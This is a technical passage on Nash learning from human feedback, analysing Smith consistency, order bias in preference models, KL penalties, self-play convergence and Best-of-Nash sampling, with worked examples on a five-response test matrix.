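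The construction also shows why Smith consistency requires Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) to equal 2Ψ(½) for every t. Shi and colleagues let the majority between the two cycles shrink towards one half. By continuity, the payoff for winning across cycles approaches Ψ(½), while the average payoff within a cycle stays at (Ψ(t) + Ψ(½) + Ψ(1−t))/3. If Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) is more than 2Ψ(½) for some t, the average within a cycle eventually exceeds the payoff for winning across cycles, and the first player has to put some probability on the dominated cycle. If the sum is less than 2Ψ(½) for some t, a single response that narrowly loses to every member of a cycle eventually earns more than the members do, as D does under min(t, ½).

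### Log-odds as the payoff

The log-odds payoff, log(t/(1−t)), satisfies the Smith condition because its values for the two orders of a pair sum to zero, which is twice its value at one half. If the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the payoff for y against z is r(y) − r(z). The opponent's choice then affects only the second term, so the first player maximises average reward, as in RLHF without a KL penalty. Shi and colleagues describe the game as a natural generalisation of RLHF to preferences that the Bradley–Terry model doesn't fit.

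On the test matrix, log-odds favoured D against a fixed opponent. In the game, the opponent drops E and D loses its advantage.

Log-odds give more weight to large majorities than the win rate does. If the majority for A over B in the test matrix rose from 60 to 80 per cent, C's probability would rise to 60 per cent under the win rate and 63 per cent under log-odds. The difference is largest near unanimity, where log-odds rise from 4.6 at 99 per cent to 6.9 at 99.9 per cent and are infinite at 100 per cent. Developers who use log-odds therefore have to keep the estimated shares away from 0 and 1.

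### When a preference model depends on order

In practice the payoff comes from a learned preference model, P_θ. Shi and colleagues treat its errors as another kind of Ψ, which may be random. For Condorcet consistency, they require P_θ(y≻y) = ½ and the right majority verdicts: whenever y beats z, the model must give P_θ(y≻z) ≥ ½ and P_θ(z≻y) < ½. For Smith consistency, the two orders must also sum to one:

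P_θ(y≻z) + P_θ(z≻y) = 1

True population shares always satisfy this equation, but a model that reads two responses in sequence may not. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain that language models encode each word's position and process later text using earlier text, so swapping the responses changes the computation. Shuffling the order during training reduces the effect, but they report that the output remains "highly asymmetric".

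A preference for whichever response comes first need not do harm. Suppose a model adds eight percentage points to the first response's share, and training always puts the policy's own response first. If the model adds the same bonus when a response meets a copy of itself, every payoff rises by the same amount and the solution stays the same. But suppose developers fix the self-comparison at one half and leave the other entries alone. Meeting a copy then earns less than it should by comparison, so the policy gains by differing from its opponent. On the test matrix, the solution now gives D about 44 per cent of the time. (The bonus would take D's share against E above 100 per cent, but capping it there makes no difference.)

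Shi and colleagues name three works whose preference models do not guarantee that the probabilities for the two orders of a pair sum to one. In the first, Munos and colleagues assume this property in their theory. For their experiments, they gave a language model a text with "Summary 1" and "Summary 2" and converted one of its output values into a probability. They trained it with the loss −log P_θ(preferred ≻ rejected), and nothing in the prompt or the loss enforces the property. As written, the loss always puts the preferred summary first. A model that always favoured the first summary would then minimise it, so the training data must in practice have varied the order.

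Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, built a ranker that reads the prompt and both candidate responses together. They acknowledge that its results may change with the order of the two responses, and they shuffle that order in training. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPPO. Like the similarly named SPO, SPPO favours sampled responses with a high average win rate against the others. It gets the win rates from PairRM, a 0.4-billion-parameter version of Jiang and colleagues' ranker.

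PairRM has changed little since. The latest version of its software in the package index is *llm-blender 0.0.2*, which Jiang, Ren and Lin released in April 2024. By September 2025, the model's repository, LLM Blender's *PairRM*, had gone more than a year without an update. PairRM remains in use as a labeller. *S-SPPO* (2026), a paper on a variant of SPPO, gives it as an example of an off-the-shelf model for choosing winning and losing responses. Recent theory also still assumes the equation, as in the account of NLHF in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026).

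### Averaging the two orders

Developers can correct the asymmetry without retraining the model. They query it in both orders and use

P̄(y≻z) = ½ [P_θ(y≻z) + 1 − P_θ(z≻y)]

Swapping y and z turns P̄ into 1 − P̄, so the two values sum to one and a response gets one half against itself. In the example with the eight-point bonus, A gets 60 per cent against D when A comes first. D gets 56 per cent when D comes first, which leaves A with 44 per cent. A's average is ½(0.60 + 0.44) = 0.52, which is its true share.

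Averaging the two orders takes a second query for each pair. SPPO might not need an extra query, because the algorithm as Wu and colleagues write it already queries the win rate in both orders, though it lists no step that averages them. Other methods could choose the order at random each time and use P_θ(y≻z) or 1 − P_θ(z≻y) accordingly. This gives the right payoff on average with one query, but adds noise.

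Jiang and colleagues already combine the two orders when they rank candidates. For each candidate y, their default rule subtracts the model's score for z over y from its score for y over z, then adds up the differences over all opponents z. This amounts to averaging the two orders on the log-odds scale. PairRM's asymmetry therefore matters when a training method uses the raw output from one order instead of this combined score.

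Averaging works less well on verdicts than on probabilities. *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting* (2023) gives each document half a point when a language model's answers about a pair conflict, and reports that the final ranking hardly depends on input order. In the preference game, however, half a point is a tie. If the model always picks the first response when two are close, D ties with A, B and C. D then no longer loses to anything, so always giving D becomes one of the solutions.

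A model can also have the symmetry built in. Zhang and colleagues represent each response by a list of numbers that the model computes without seeing the other response. In the smallest version, y has two numbers, (a_y, b_y), and the log-odds of y over z are

a_y b_z − b_y a_z

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so comparing a response with itself gives zero. If b is the same constant for every response, the formula reduces to a Bradley–Terry model. If the responses are evenly spaced around a circle, it produces a cycle. Longer lists can represent any set of log-odds. The model processes each response only once, so comparing K responses takes K passes instead of roughly K². In experiments, the model reproduced artificial cycles almost perfectly and did better than a Bradley–Terry reward model on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

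Enforcing symmetry doesn't have to make a model less accurate. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) studies annotators who also grade how strongly they prefer a response. Its reward models often performed better with mirror-image thresholds for "y is slightly better" and "z is slightly better" than with separately learned ones. But symmetry doesn't correct a wrong majority verdict, and if a model overrates long responses in both orders, averaging over the orders preserves the error.

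### Covered responses inside the Smith set

Even with a perfect preference model, a Smith-consistent game can produce a response that another response covers. Each entry in the following matrix is the share of people who prefer the row response to the column response.

| | x | y | z | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| y | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| z | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
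| w | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Response x beats y, y beats z, z beats w, and w beats x, so all four are in the Smith set. Since y beats only z, and x beats both y and z, x covers y. Yet the only solution of the win-rate game gives 4/9 of the probability to y, 1/9 to z, 4/9 to w and none to x. Against this mixture, x wins 42 per cent of the time.

This happens because w beats x with 70 per cent but y with only 55. Whether one response covers another depends on which contests each wins, while the win rate also depends on how badly they lose. Using log-odds as the payoff gives almost the same mixture. Individuals who each rank the responses consistently could produce this matrix, since the shares around every cycle of three responses sum to between 1 and 2.

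If Ψ is non-decreasing and meets the Smith condition, the argument for the win rate still works, and the game excludes unanimously dominated responses. But Smith consistency doesn't require Ψ to be non-decreasing, so Ψ could reward a narrow win more than a broad one. Suppose Ψ is 1 for a 60 per cent win, 0.1 for a win of 80 per cent or more, and the corresponding negative amounts for losses. Let X′ beat Y, Y beat Z, and Z beat both X and X′, each with 60 per cent. Let X beat Y with 80 per cent, and let everyone prefer X to X′. The solution gives X′, Y and Z a probability of one third each, and X a probability of zero. A developer would have little reason to choose such a payoff, but a badly distorted preference model could produce one.

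To also exclude covered responses, developers can ignore the size of each majority and use a *step payoff* of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. If x covers y, then x earns at least as much as y against every opponent, and more against x and y. A policy that sometimes gives y would therefore lose to the same policy with y replaced by x. In the example, the resulting policy gives x, z and w with probability 1/3 each and never gives y.

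Step payoffs jump at one half, so the theorem that assumes continuity doesn't cover them. Shi and colleagues prove separately that step payoffs are Smith consistent, even when the reward for a win and the penalty for a loss are unequal. The two-cycle construction isn't a counterexample for them, because even the narrowest win across cycles earns the full reward.

The same jump makes the step solution sensitive to small estimation errors. If the estimated share of annotators who prefer x to y falls from 51 to 49 per cent, y covers x instead. The step solution then gives y the one-third probability that x had, while the win-rate solution doesn't change. Developers would need about 6,800 annotators for that pair to have a 95 per cent chance of correctly identifying which response the majority prefers.

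Errors that do not move an estimate across 50 per cent can change the win-rate solution but not the step solution. If the estimate for z over w fell from 70 to 60 per cent, y's share under the win rate would drop from 44 to 29 per cent. A steep continuous payoff, such as tanh(k(t − ½)), does not remove this trade-off. It satisfies the Smith condition for every positive k, but in this example it replaces y with x only when k is above about 26, and at those values an error of two percentage points in the closest contest is again enough to bring y back.

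## The KL penalty and inexact training

Smith consistency covers only the exact solution of the game without a KL penalty. In practice, the KL penalty and how far training stops from equilibrium determine how much probability dominated responses regain.

Munos and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A preference model may be most accurate on the kind of response that the reference policy writes, and developers may want to stay near a policy they already know to be safe. In their version of the game, both players pay for moving away from the reference:

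P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

### The penalised solution

Suppose the opponent's policy π′ stays fixed. Each response y then has a fixed win rate P(y≻π′), and the first player faces the RLHF objective with this win rate as the reward. The closed form for that objective gives the best reply, which is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(P(y≻π′)/τ). Munos and colleagues prove that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium. Both players use the same policy there, so each policy is the best reply to itself:

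π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y≻π)/τ)

Because π appears on both sides of this formula, one has to solve for it numerically. IPO has the same formula with a fixed distribution μ in place of the second π. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou, Fazel and Du, 2025) calls the solution a *quantal response equilibrium*, the economists' term for an equilibrium in which players choose better options more often but sometimes choose worse ones.

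Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the ratio of two responses' exponential factors is at most exp(1/τ). Every response that the reference policy can produce therefore keeps a positive probability. If the reference policy can produce a dominated response, NLHF with a KL penalty is not Smith consistent for any τ above zero.

How much probability the dominated responses keep depends on τ. Take the test matrix with a uniform reference policy, and let d and e be the probabilities of D and E. By symmetry, A, B and C are equally likely. Against this policy, D's win rate exceeds A's by 0.42e − 0.02, and E's falls short of A's by 0.05 + 0.42d, so

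π(D)/π(A) = exp((0.42e − 0.02)/τ)

π(E)/π(A) = exp(−(0.05 + 0.42d)/τ)

Solving these two equations gives the following probabilities, in per cent. The last column shows how often IPO would produce D from the same reference policy, with equal sampling.

| τ | A, B, C (each) | D | E | D under IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 | 21.4 | 17.7 | 22 |
| 0.1 | 23.6 | 24.0 | 5.2 | 37 |
| 0.01 | 31.9 | 4.4 | 0.03 | over 99 |
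| 0.005 | 33.1 | 0.6 | under 0.01 | over 99 |

At τ = 0.1, the dominated response D is the most likely of the five. The penalty keeps some probability on E, and D gains because it beats E so heavily. D is more likely than A, B and C as long as E's share is above 1/21, which happens when τ is above about 0.093. Lowering τ has opposite effects under the two methods, because only IPO's fixed opponent keeps producing E.

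Once E is rare, D's probability is about exp(−0.02/τ) times A's. The 0.02 is half the margin by which A, B and C beat D, and τ has to be several times smaller than 0.02 to exclude D. Reducing D to 1 per cent requires a τ of about 0.0057. D's probability also depends on the reference policy, which multiplies the whole expression. If the reference probability is 60 per cent for D and 10 per cent for each of the other four, D's probability is still 21 per cent at τ = 0.01.

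### Bounds on the probability outside the Smith set

A single inequality covers both the penalty and incomplete training. Let π\* be a solution of the game without a penalty, and suppose it beats every response outside the Smith set with a win rate of at least ½ + δ. Let π be any other policy, with total probability m outside the set. Against π's responses inside the set, π\* wins at least half the time. Against those outside, it wins at least ½ + δ. Therefore

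P(π\* ≻ π) ≥ ½ + δm

To measure how far a policy is from equilibrium, researchers use the *duality gap*, the best win rate that any opponent has against the policy minus the policy's own worst win rate. An opponent that wins a share w of comparisons leaves the policy with 1 − w, so the gap is 2w − 1 for the strongest opponent. By the inequality above, the gap is at least 2δm, which gives

m ≤ gap / (2δ)

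In the test matrix δ is 0.02, because the even mixture of A, B and C beats D 52 per cent of the time. A gap of 0.02 therefore allows up to half of the probability to lie outside the Smith set. A policy that gives D half the time and A, B and C a sixth of the time each reaches this limit, since its strongest opponents win only 51 per cent of the time. To guarantee that dominated responses make up at most 1 per cent, training would have to reduce the gap to 0.0004, at which no opponent wins more than 50.02 per cent of the time. Larger majorities make this easier, and if δ were 0.20, a gap of 0.02 would allow only 5 per cent of the probability outside the Smith set.

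For the penalised solution, we can also bound m directly. At equilibrium π\* cannot win the penalised game against π, so P(π\*≻π) is at most ½ + τ KL(π\*‖π_ref) − τ KL(π‖π_ref). Combining this with the inequality gives

m ≤ τ KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) / δ

With the uniform reference the divergence is log(5/3), or 0.51, so at τ = 0.01 the bound is 26 per cent. This is well above the true figure of 4.4 per cent, but the bound applies to any preference matrix. It also shows that the problem gets worse with a strong penalty, narrow majorities, and a reference policy that rarely writes the best responses.

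### Self-play without a penalty

The oldest way to look for the equilibrium is to leave out the penalty and update the policy against itself:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y≻π_t))

Here η is the step size. This is the *multiplicative weights* update, and self-play preference optimisation, in both its SPO and SPPO versions, is based on it. Its guarantee concerns the average of all the policies produced during training. The last policy may never settle. Deploying the average of many large language models would mean storing and running all of them, so most recent work aims for *last-iterate convergence*, in which the final policy approaches the solution. (Averaging is cheap in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* by Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), where the policy is just a list of probabilities for sampled responses.)

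*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with three responses in a cycle, each preferred to the next, two by majorities of 90 per cent and one by 80 per cent. The equilibrium gives two responses a probability of 4/11 each and the third 3/11. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO all circled this point and moved away from it.

Such cycling need not bring dominated responses back. On the test matrix, the average win rate of A, B and C against any policy exceeds E's by at least 0.05 and D's by 0.02 − 0.42e, where e is E's share of the policy. Each update therefore shrinks E relative to the geometric mean of A, B and C, and once E's share stays below 1/21, each update shrinks D too. Both shares go to zero even while the policy swings between A, B and C. The last policy would be far from the equilibrium mixture and might give almost only A, but it would still lie inside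 the Smith set. This holds for exact updates; an estimated win rate that is off by two percentage points could cancel D's disadvantage.

### Methods that keep the penalty

With a KL penalty, the simplest procedure is to repeatedly replace the policy with its best reply. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that this converges at a geometric rate if a measure of the size of the preferences is below one. On the test matrix with a uniform reference, the procedure converges when τ = 0.1. Below about τ = 0.046, small deviations among A, B and C grow with each step, so the procedure fails at the small penalties that would exclude D.

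Most methods move only part of the way at each step. Several of them fit one formula, in which c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log π_ref(y) + η P(y≻π′_t) + c

They differ in the opponent π′_t.

- In penalised *online mirror descent*, the opponent is the current policy. *Online IPO*, which applies the IPO loss to the policy's own samples, is a practical version.
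- In *Nash-MD*, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, the opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference. It is a geometric mixture, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities with weights 1 − ητ and ητ.
- In EGPO, the opponent is a trial policy. The algorithm first takes the step above against the current policy, then goes back and repeats the step against the result. The second step thus responds to where the opponent is heading.

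Munos and colleagues prove that after T updates with a decreasing step size, the KL divergence between the last Nash-MD policy and the penalised solution is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)). This bound guarantees a divergence of at most 0.01 after about 80,000 updates at τ = 0.1 and 8 million at τ = 0.01. For EGPO, Zhou and colleagues prove *linear* convergence, in which the bound on the divergence is multiplied by 1 − ητ at each update. With five responses and the largest step size their theorem allows, the bound halves about every 77 updates at τ = 0.1 and every 760 at τ = 0.01.

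The table summarises the results Zhou and colleagues report for these and related methods, omitting logarithmic factors. Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) is a close variant of mirror descent, and magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) is another method with a last-iterate guarantee.

| Method | Policy covered by the guarantee | Distance from the penalised solution after T updates | Updates needed for a gap of ε in the original game |
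|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO | average | not given | 1/ε² |
| Nash-MD | last | 1/T | not given |
| INPO | last | 1/T | not given |
| MPO | last | (1/(1 + ητ))^T | no fixed number |
| EGPO | last | (1 − ητ)^T | 1/ε |

*Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives a rate of 1/ε² for MPO in the last column.

EGPO reaches a small gap in the original game by using a small penalty. With a uniform reference over n responses, Zhou and colleagues set τ = ε/(4 log n). To guarantee at most 1 per cent outside the Smith set of the test matrix, this formula would give a τ of about 0.00006, roughly ninety times smaller than the value that reduces D to 1 per cent. Small penalties also have a drawback when the win rates are estimates, because the theorem then adds a noise term to the divergence. This term is proportional to the variance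 of the estimates divided by τ, so a penalty ten times smaller makes it ten times larger.

In their language model experiment, Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2b, a small model, on prompts from a safety dataset. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on preference data, served as the true preference. The table shows how often each row's policy beat each opponent, for the two best checkpoints of each method.

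| | Reference policy | Nash-MD | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | 77% | 53–56% | 51–53% |
| MPO | 70–72% | 51–54% | |
| Nash-MD | 73% | | 46–49% |

MPO beats Nash-MD directly but does worse than Nash-MD against the reference. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign of non-transitive preferences, but the majorities still rank the policies in a consistent order, so there is no Condorcet cycle. The result does show that a policy's win rate against one fixed opponent can be a poor guide to how it does against others.

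### Training shared parameters

The theorems so far treat the policy as a table with a separate entry for each response, but a language model computes all its probabilities from shared parameters. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study this more realistic case in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They show that self-play by gradient steps, using two sampled responses at a time, is the same as Online IPO up to scaling and clipping. They also prove that the last policy approaches the penalised solution when the penalty is strong enough. Their experiments with a small penalty did not show steady improvement, but they leave open whether the theorem's condition is necessary.

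To remove this condition, they add a second penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the policy. Training proceeds in rounds:

1. Solve the game with both penalties, one towards the reference policy and one towards the copy. Their combined strength makes this easier than the original game.
2. Replace the copy with the new policy and repeat.

Over the rounds, the policy and its copy converge, so the second penalty fades and the policy approaches the solution for the original τ. The practical version, *Nash Prox*, updates the copy slightly after every step. The second penalty stabilises training but doesn't change the solution, so on the test matrix with τ = 0.1 the limiting policy would still produce D 24 per cent of the time. The penalty could help exclude D by letting developers use a smaller τ.

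Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B with a small judge model and compared the resulting models using a larger judge. Nash Prox won 53.4 per cent of comparisons with Online DPO and 56.3 per cent with Online IPO. Online DPO won 52.8 per cent of comparisons with Online IPO, even though it isn't designed to solve the game. They left out Nash-MD and EGPO because the existing implementations would have needed on the order of a thousand GPU-hours per configuration.

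### Moving the reference policy

Developers can also keep a moderate penalty and update the reference policy instead. COMAL starts with the initial model as the reference, solves the penalised game, makes the solution the new reference, and repeats. Each round multiplies the policy by another exponential factor, so the original reference has less influence. MPO also updates the reference during training.

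From a uniform start on the test matrix with τ = 0.1, D's probability after successive rounds is

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 24.0% | 22.4% | 19.6% | 5.7% | 1.0% |

Progress is slow at first because E is still present. After that, each round multiplies the ratio of D to A by about exp(−0.2), or 0.82. Ten rounds at τ = 0.1 have roughly the same effect as one round at τ = 0.01.

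Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues prove that COMAL's last policy converges to an equilibrium of the game without a penalty, and that solving each round approximately can be enough. But their theorem assumes an equilibrium that gives positive probability to every response the initial model can produce. No such equilibrium exists if the initial model can produce a dominated response, so the theorem doesn't cover that case.

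For exact rounds, we can fill this part of the gap. Let π_k be the policy after round k, and let π\* be an equilibrium whose responses the initial model can all produce. The solution of each round satisfies

log π_{k+1}(y) = log π_k(y) + P(y≻π_{k+1})/τ − log Z

1. Averaging over responses from π_{k+1} gives KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k) = 1/(2τ) − log Z, because a policy wins half its comparisons with itself. A divergence can't be negative, so log Z is at most 1/(2τ).
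2. Averaging over responses from π\* shows that KL(π\*‖π_k) − KL(π\*‖π_{k+1}) equals P(π\*≻π_{k+1})/τ − log Z. By the first step, this is at least (P(π\*≻π_{k+1}) − ½)/τ.
3. If π_{k+1} has probability m outside the Smith set, the divergence from π\* therefore falls by at least δm/τ.

The divergence starts at a finite value and cannot go below zero, so the probabilities outside the Smith set, added up over all rounds, are at most τ KL(π\*‖π₀)/δ, where π₀ is the initial model. These probabilities must therefore shrink to zero, which means the dominated responses disappear. This does not prove that the policy settles on one mixture.

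A similar restriction applies to *optimistic multiplicative weights*, which uses no penalty. At each update it takes a trial step based on the previous opponent, then a real step from the same starting point based on the trial policy. Chen and colleagues prove that its last policy converges linearly after an initial period, provided some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. They cite an earlier result by Wei and colleagues that requires a unique equilibrium instead. The test matrix has a unique equilibrium, but the convergence rate in that result can be exponentially slow.

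### The COMAL experiments

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B with COMAL for 18 iterations, updating the reference after every six. They compared it with INPO and with iterative IPO, which updates its reference at every iteration. COMAL won at least 60.2 per cent of comparisons with each of the other methods on Llama and at least 56.9 per cent on Qwen. On Llama, INPO and iterative IPO got rapidly worse after the sixth iteration when the penalty was small, so Liu and colleagues used their best checkpoints for the comparison. COMAL won 90.4 per cent of comparisons with the original model, slightly less than the other main methods did.

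The penalties in these runs were mostly small. The settings that Liu and colleagues report imply that τ was about 0.0007 for Qwen and for the first six Llama iterations, and about 0.033 for the remaining Llama iterations. On the test matrix with a uniform reference, the exact solution would almost never give D at the smaller value, but would give it 17 per cent of the time at the larger. At the smaller value, stopping training well short of the exact solution is a greater risk than the penalty itself.

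The majorities in Liu and colleagues' simulated preferences never form a cycle, which limits what their experiment can show about cycles. To simulate a diverse population, they averaged the predictions of two Bradley–Terry reward models, r₁ and r₂. Let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be the leads of y over z under the two models. Then y beats z when ½σ(Δ₁) + ½σ(Δ₂) > ½, which is the same as σ(Δ₁) > σ(−Δ₂), or Δ₁ + Δ₂ > 0. One response therefore beats another exactly when it has the higher total reward r₁ + r₂. This rules out cycles, even though the vote shares don't fit a single Bradley–Terry model. In any list of responses without ties, the one with the highest total is the Condorcet winner, and all the others are pairwise dominated.

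### Win rates and dominated responses

For the language model experiments described here, Munos, Zhou, Tiapkin, Liu and their colleagues report win rates, not the probability of dominated responses. Liu and colleagues also plot response probabilities for their three-response cycle, but none of those responses is dominated. The colour experiment by Maura-Rivero and colleagues gives more direct evidence. Self-play almost never chose a dominated colour, though there were only three possible answers.

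Win rates are a weak way to detect dominated responses. On the test matrix, a policy that gives D half the time loses to the ideal mixture by only 51 per cent to 49. The Nash Prox comparisons could not detect that difference, because their confidence intervals are about 1.7 percentage points either way. They could only just detect a policy that always gives D, which would lose by 52 to 48. A win rate of 90 per cent over the original model does not rule out dominated responses either, because the original may be much worse.

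Researchers could measure the probability directly in experiments where a model supplies the preferences. For each prompt, they could collect a fixed list of responses, query the model on every pair, find the Smith set, and count how often the trained policy's responses fall outside it. With the two averaged reward models in the COMAL experiments, they would only need to add the two scores for each response.

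## Choosing among sampled responses, and how often no response beats all others

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and choose among several of its responses to each prompt, which is called *inference-time alignment*. This works even for models that are available only through a company's interface, without access to the parameters. The usual method is *best-of-N*, which draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest reward. If the reward comes from a Bradley–Terry fit, best-of-N also follows the Borda rule. On the test matrix with equal sampling, it returns D whenever D is among the candidates, so drawing more candidates makes D more likely.

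Hosseini and colleagues replace the reward with a game among the candidates. Their method, *Best-of-Nash*, has four steps:

1. Draw N responses independently from the reference policy.
2. Query a preference model once for each pair. For the reverse order, use one minus the answer.
3. Solve the linear program of the NLHF game for this N-by-N matrix.
4. Draw the final response from the solution.

With 64 candidates, the second step takes 2,016 queries per prompt. The algorithm as written always puts the earlier-drawn candidate first, so a model biased toward the first response still distorts the matrix. Averaging both orders would correct this but double the number of queries.

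### How close the result is to equilibrium

Two quantities determine the guarantee. The first, ε, is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy. The second is the *coverage* C. Hosseini and colleagues define it as a maximum over policies, which works out to one divided by the reference probability of the least likely response. They prove that the duality gap, averaged over samples, is at most 3εC, provided that

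N ≥ 4C log(2/ε)

The proof covers two ways an opponent could beat the resulting policy. First, an opponent restricted to the sample wins at most half the time under the preference model, but its true win rate may be higher because the model's errors may be largest on the responses the two policies use. An average error of ε over the reference policy's pairs can grow by a factor of at most C when the policies concentrate on rare responses. Second, the strongest opponent may be a response missing from the sample, but the condition on N makes this unlikely.

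On the test matrix with a uniform reference policy, C is 5. For ε = 0.01, the theorem requires 106 samples and guarantees a gap of at most 0.15. A policy that always gives D has a gap of 0.04, so the theorem doesn't exclude it. By the earlier link between the gap and dominated responses, keeping dominated responses to 1 per cent requires a gap of at most 0.0004. The theorem guarantees this only if the model's error is below 0.003 percentage points.

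The guarantee is even weaker for ordinary text. C is at least the number of possible responses, so N must also exceed that number. With 64 samples and an error of 0.1, the theorem covers only prompts with five or fewer possible responses.

Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. They take K equally likely responses and a preference model under which y₁ narrowly beats all the others, which tie among themselves. Under the true preferences, y₁ might beat y₂ by three times that margin, or y₂ might narrowly beat y₁. A method that uses only the model's estimates can't distinguish these cases, so whatever probability it gives y₁, the gap is at least εC/(2√2) in one of them. This error is unavoidable even though only the majority between y₁ and y₂ is uncertain. They also cite Huang and colleagues' result that when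 a true reward exists, the best possible error grows only with the square root of coverage.

### The mirror-descent variant

Solving the linear program becomes slow for large N, so Hosseini and colleagues offer a second algorithm, *Nash mirror descent*. It keeps two policies over the candidates, a current policy and a second one, both uniform at the start. At each update, it computes every candidate's win rate r(y) against the current policy. It multiplies the second policy's probabilities by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales them, then applies the same factor again to get the next current policy. The output is the average of all the current policies. With β = 2 and enough updates, the gap is at most 5εC.

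Both algorithms need the same preference-model queries, so the variant saves time only in the computation that follows. It is also inexact, because its average includes the uniform starting policy and so leaves every candidate with some probability. For the test matrix with ε = 0.01 and N = 106, the theorem requires 197 updates. If there are equal numbers of each response at the start and the updates use the true shares, the averaged policy still gives D about 18 per cent of the time.

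### When the sample misses the Smith set

If the preference model's predictions are correct and the solution is exact, we can calculate the probability of a dominated response without using the duality gap. Let S be the Smith set of the full list of responses, and suppose the sample contains at least one member of S. The sampled members of S beat every other response in the sample, so they contain the sample's Smith set, which is the smallest group whose members beat everything outside it. The exact solution puts probability only on the sample's Smith set, so the output belongs to S.

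If none of the N sampled responses is in S, they are all pairwise dominated, and so is the output. This happens with probability (1 − p)^N, where p is the total probability that the reference policy gives S.

| Reference probability of the Smith set | Dominated output with 64 samples | Samples needed to reduce this to 1% | Pairs to compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 44 | 946 |
| 5% | 3.8% | 90 | 4,005 |
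| 2% | 27% | 228 | 25,878 |
| 1% | 53% | 459 | 105,111 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 4,603 | about 10.6 million |

The size of the majorities doesn't affect these figures. Unlike training with a KL penalty, Best-of-Nash excludes even a narrow loser such as D whenever the sample includes a member of S. However, it can only choose from what the reference policy writes. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that neither of their algorithms can recover good responses that have negligible probability under the base model, and that these cases still require fine-tuning.

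The same calculation applies to any method that picks from a sample. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) label each response good or bad. They show that if each sampled response is good with probability p, then (1/p) log(1/q) samples are enough to include a good one with probability at least 1 − q. For p = 2 per cent and q = 1 per cent, this gives 231 samples, close to the exact figure of 228. Their method then learns to compare responses and runs a tournament among the candidates.

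A single-elimination tournament, with the majority deciding each match, can also save queries. It takes 63 comparisons for 64 candidates, instead of the 2,016 needed to compare every pair. A member of S can lose only to another member of S, so if the sample contains one, the winner belongs to S. But the tournament lacks other properties of the Nash solution. In the boiler example, Z can eliminate X, Y can eliminate Z, and X′ can then beat Y and win, even though everyone prefers X to X′ and both were candidates. Best-of-Nash could output X′ only if X were missing from the sample.

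### Experiments with Best-of-Nash

Hosseini and colleagues tested the two algorithms on 100 prompts from each of three datasets, TL;DR (summaries), HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) and UltraFeedback (instruction following). For the main results, a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters wrote 64 candidates per prompt, and a preference model of the same size compared them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judged the chosen response against a reference answer from the dataset in both orders, and a win or loss counted only if the two verdicts agreed. The table gives wins plus half the draws, in per cent. Borda best-of-N uses the same preference model but returns the candidate with the highest average preference share against the others.

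| Dataset | One random response | Best-of-Nash | Nash mirror descent | Borda best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 62.9 | 73.5 | 73.1 | 72.5 |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1 | 68.8 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9 | 48.8 | 46.7 | 45.7 |

All three ways of choosing do much better than picking a response at random. On TL;DR, the new algorithms also match the Llama model fine-tuned with DPO. Replacing the preference model with PairRM, which is twenty times smaller, has little effect on their TL;DR results. Best-of-Nash and the Borda rule differ by only one to three points, too little to distinguish from chance with 100 prompts.

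In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues compared Best-of-Nash with ordinary best-of-N. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a preference model from the same 4-billion-parameter base on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, then drew 128 candidates for each prompt. A random candidate scored 47 per cent against the response people had preferred in the dataset, the reward model's best-of-N choice scored 64 per cent, and the Best-of-Nash choice scored 68 per cent.

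In a third test, they fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model with Nash-MD for one pass through HelpSteer2. It scored 41.5 per cent, up from 34.2 before training. Best-of-Nash scored 50.5 and Nash mirror descent 52.0, both without training the base model. The model was small and the training brief, so this comparison is weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. The inference-time methods also generate and compare 64 responses for every answer, while the fine-tuned model generates one.

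In all these tests, one learned model chooses the response and another grades it, so shared biases would look like success. The scores, like the win rates in the training experiments, don't measure how often the output is dominated. An independent check would need the judge to compare every pair of candidates.

### How often random panels produce a Condorcet winner

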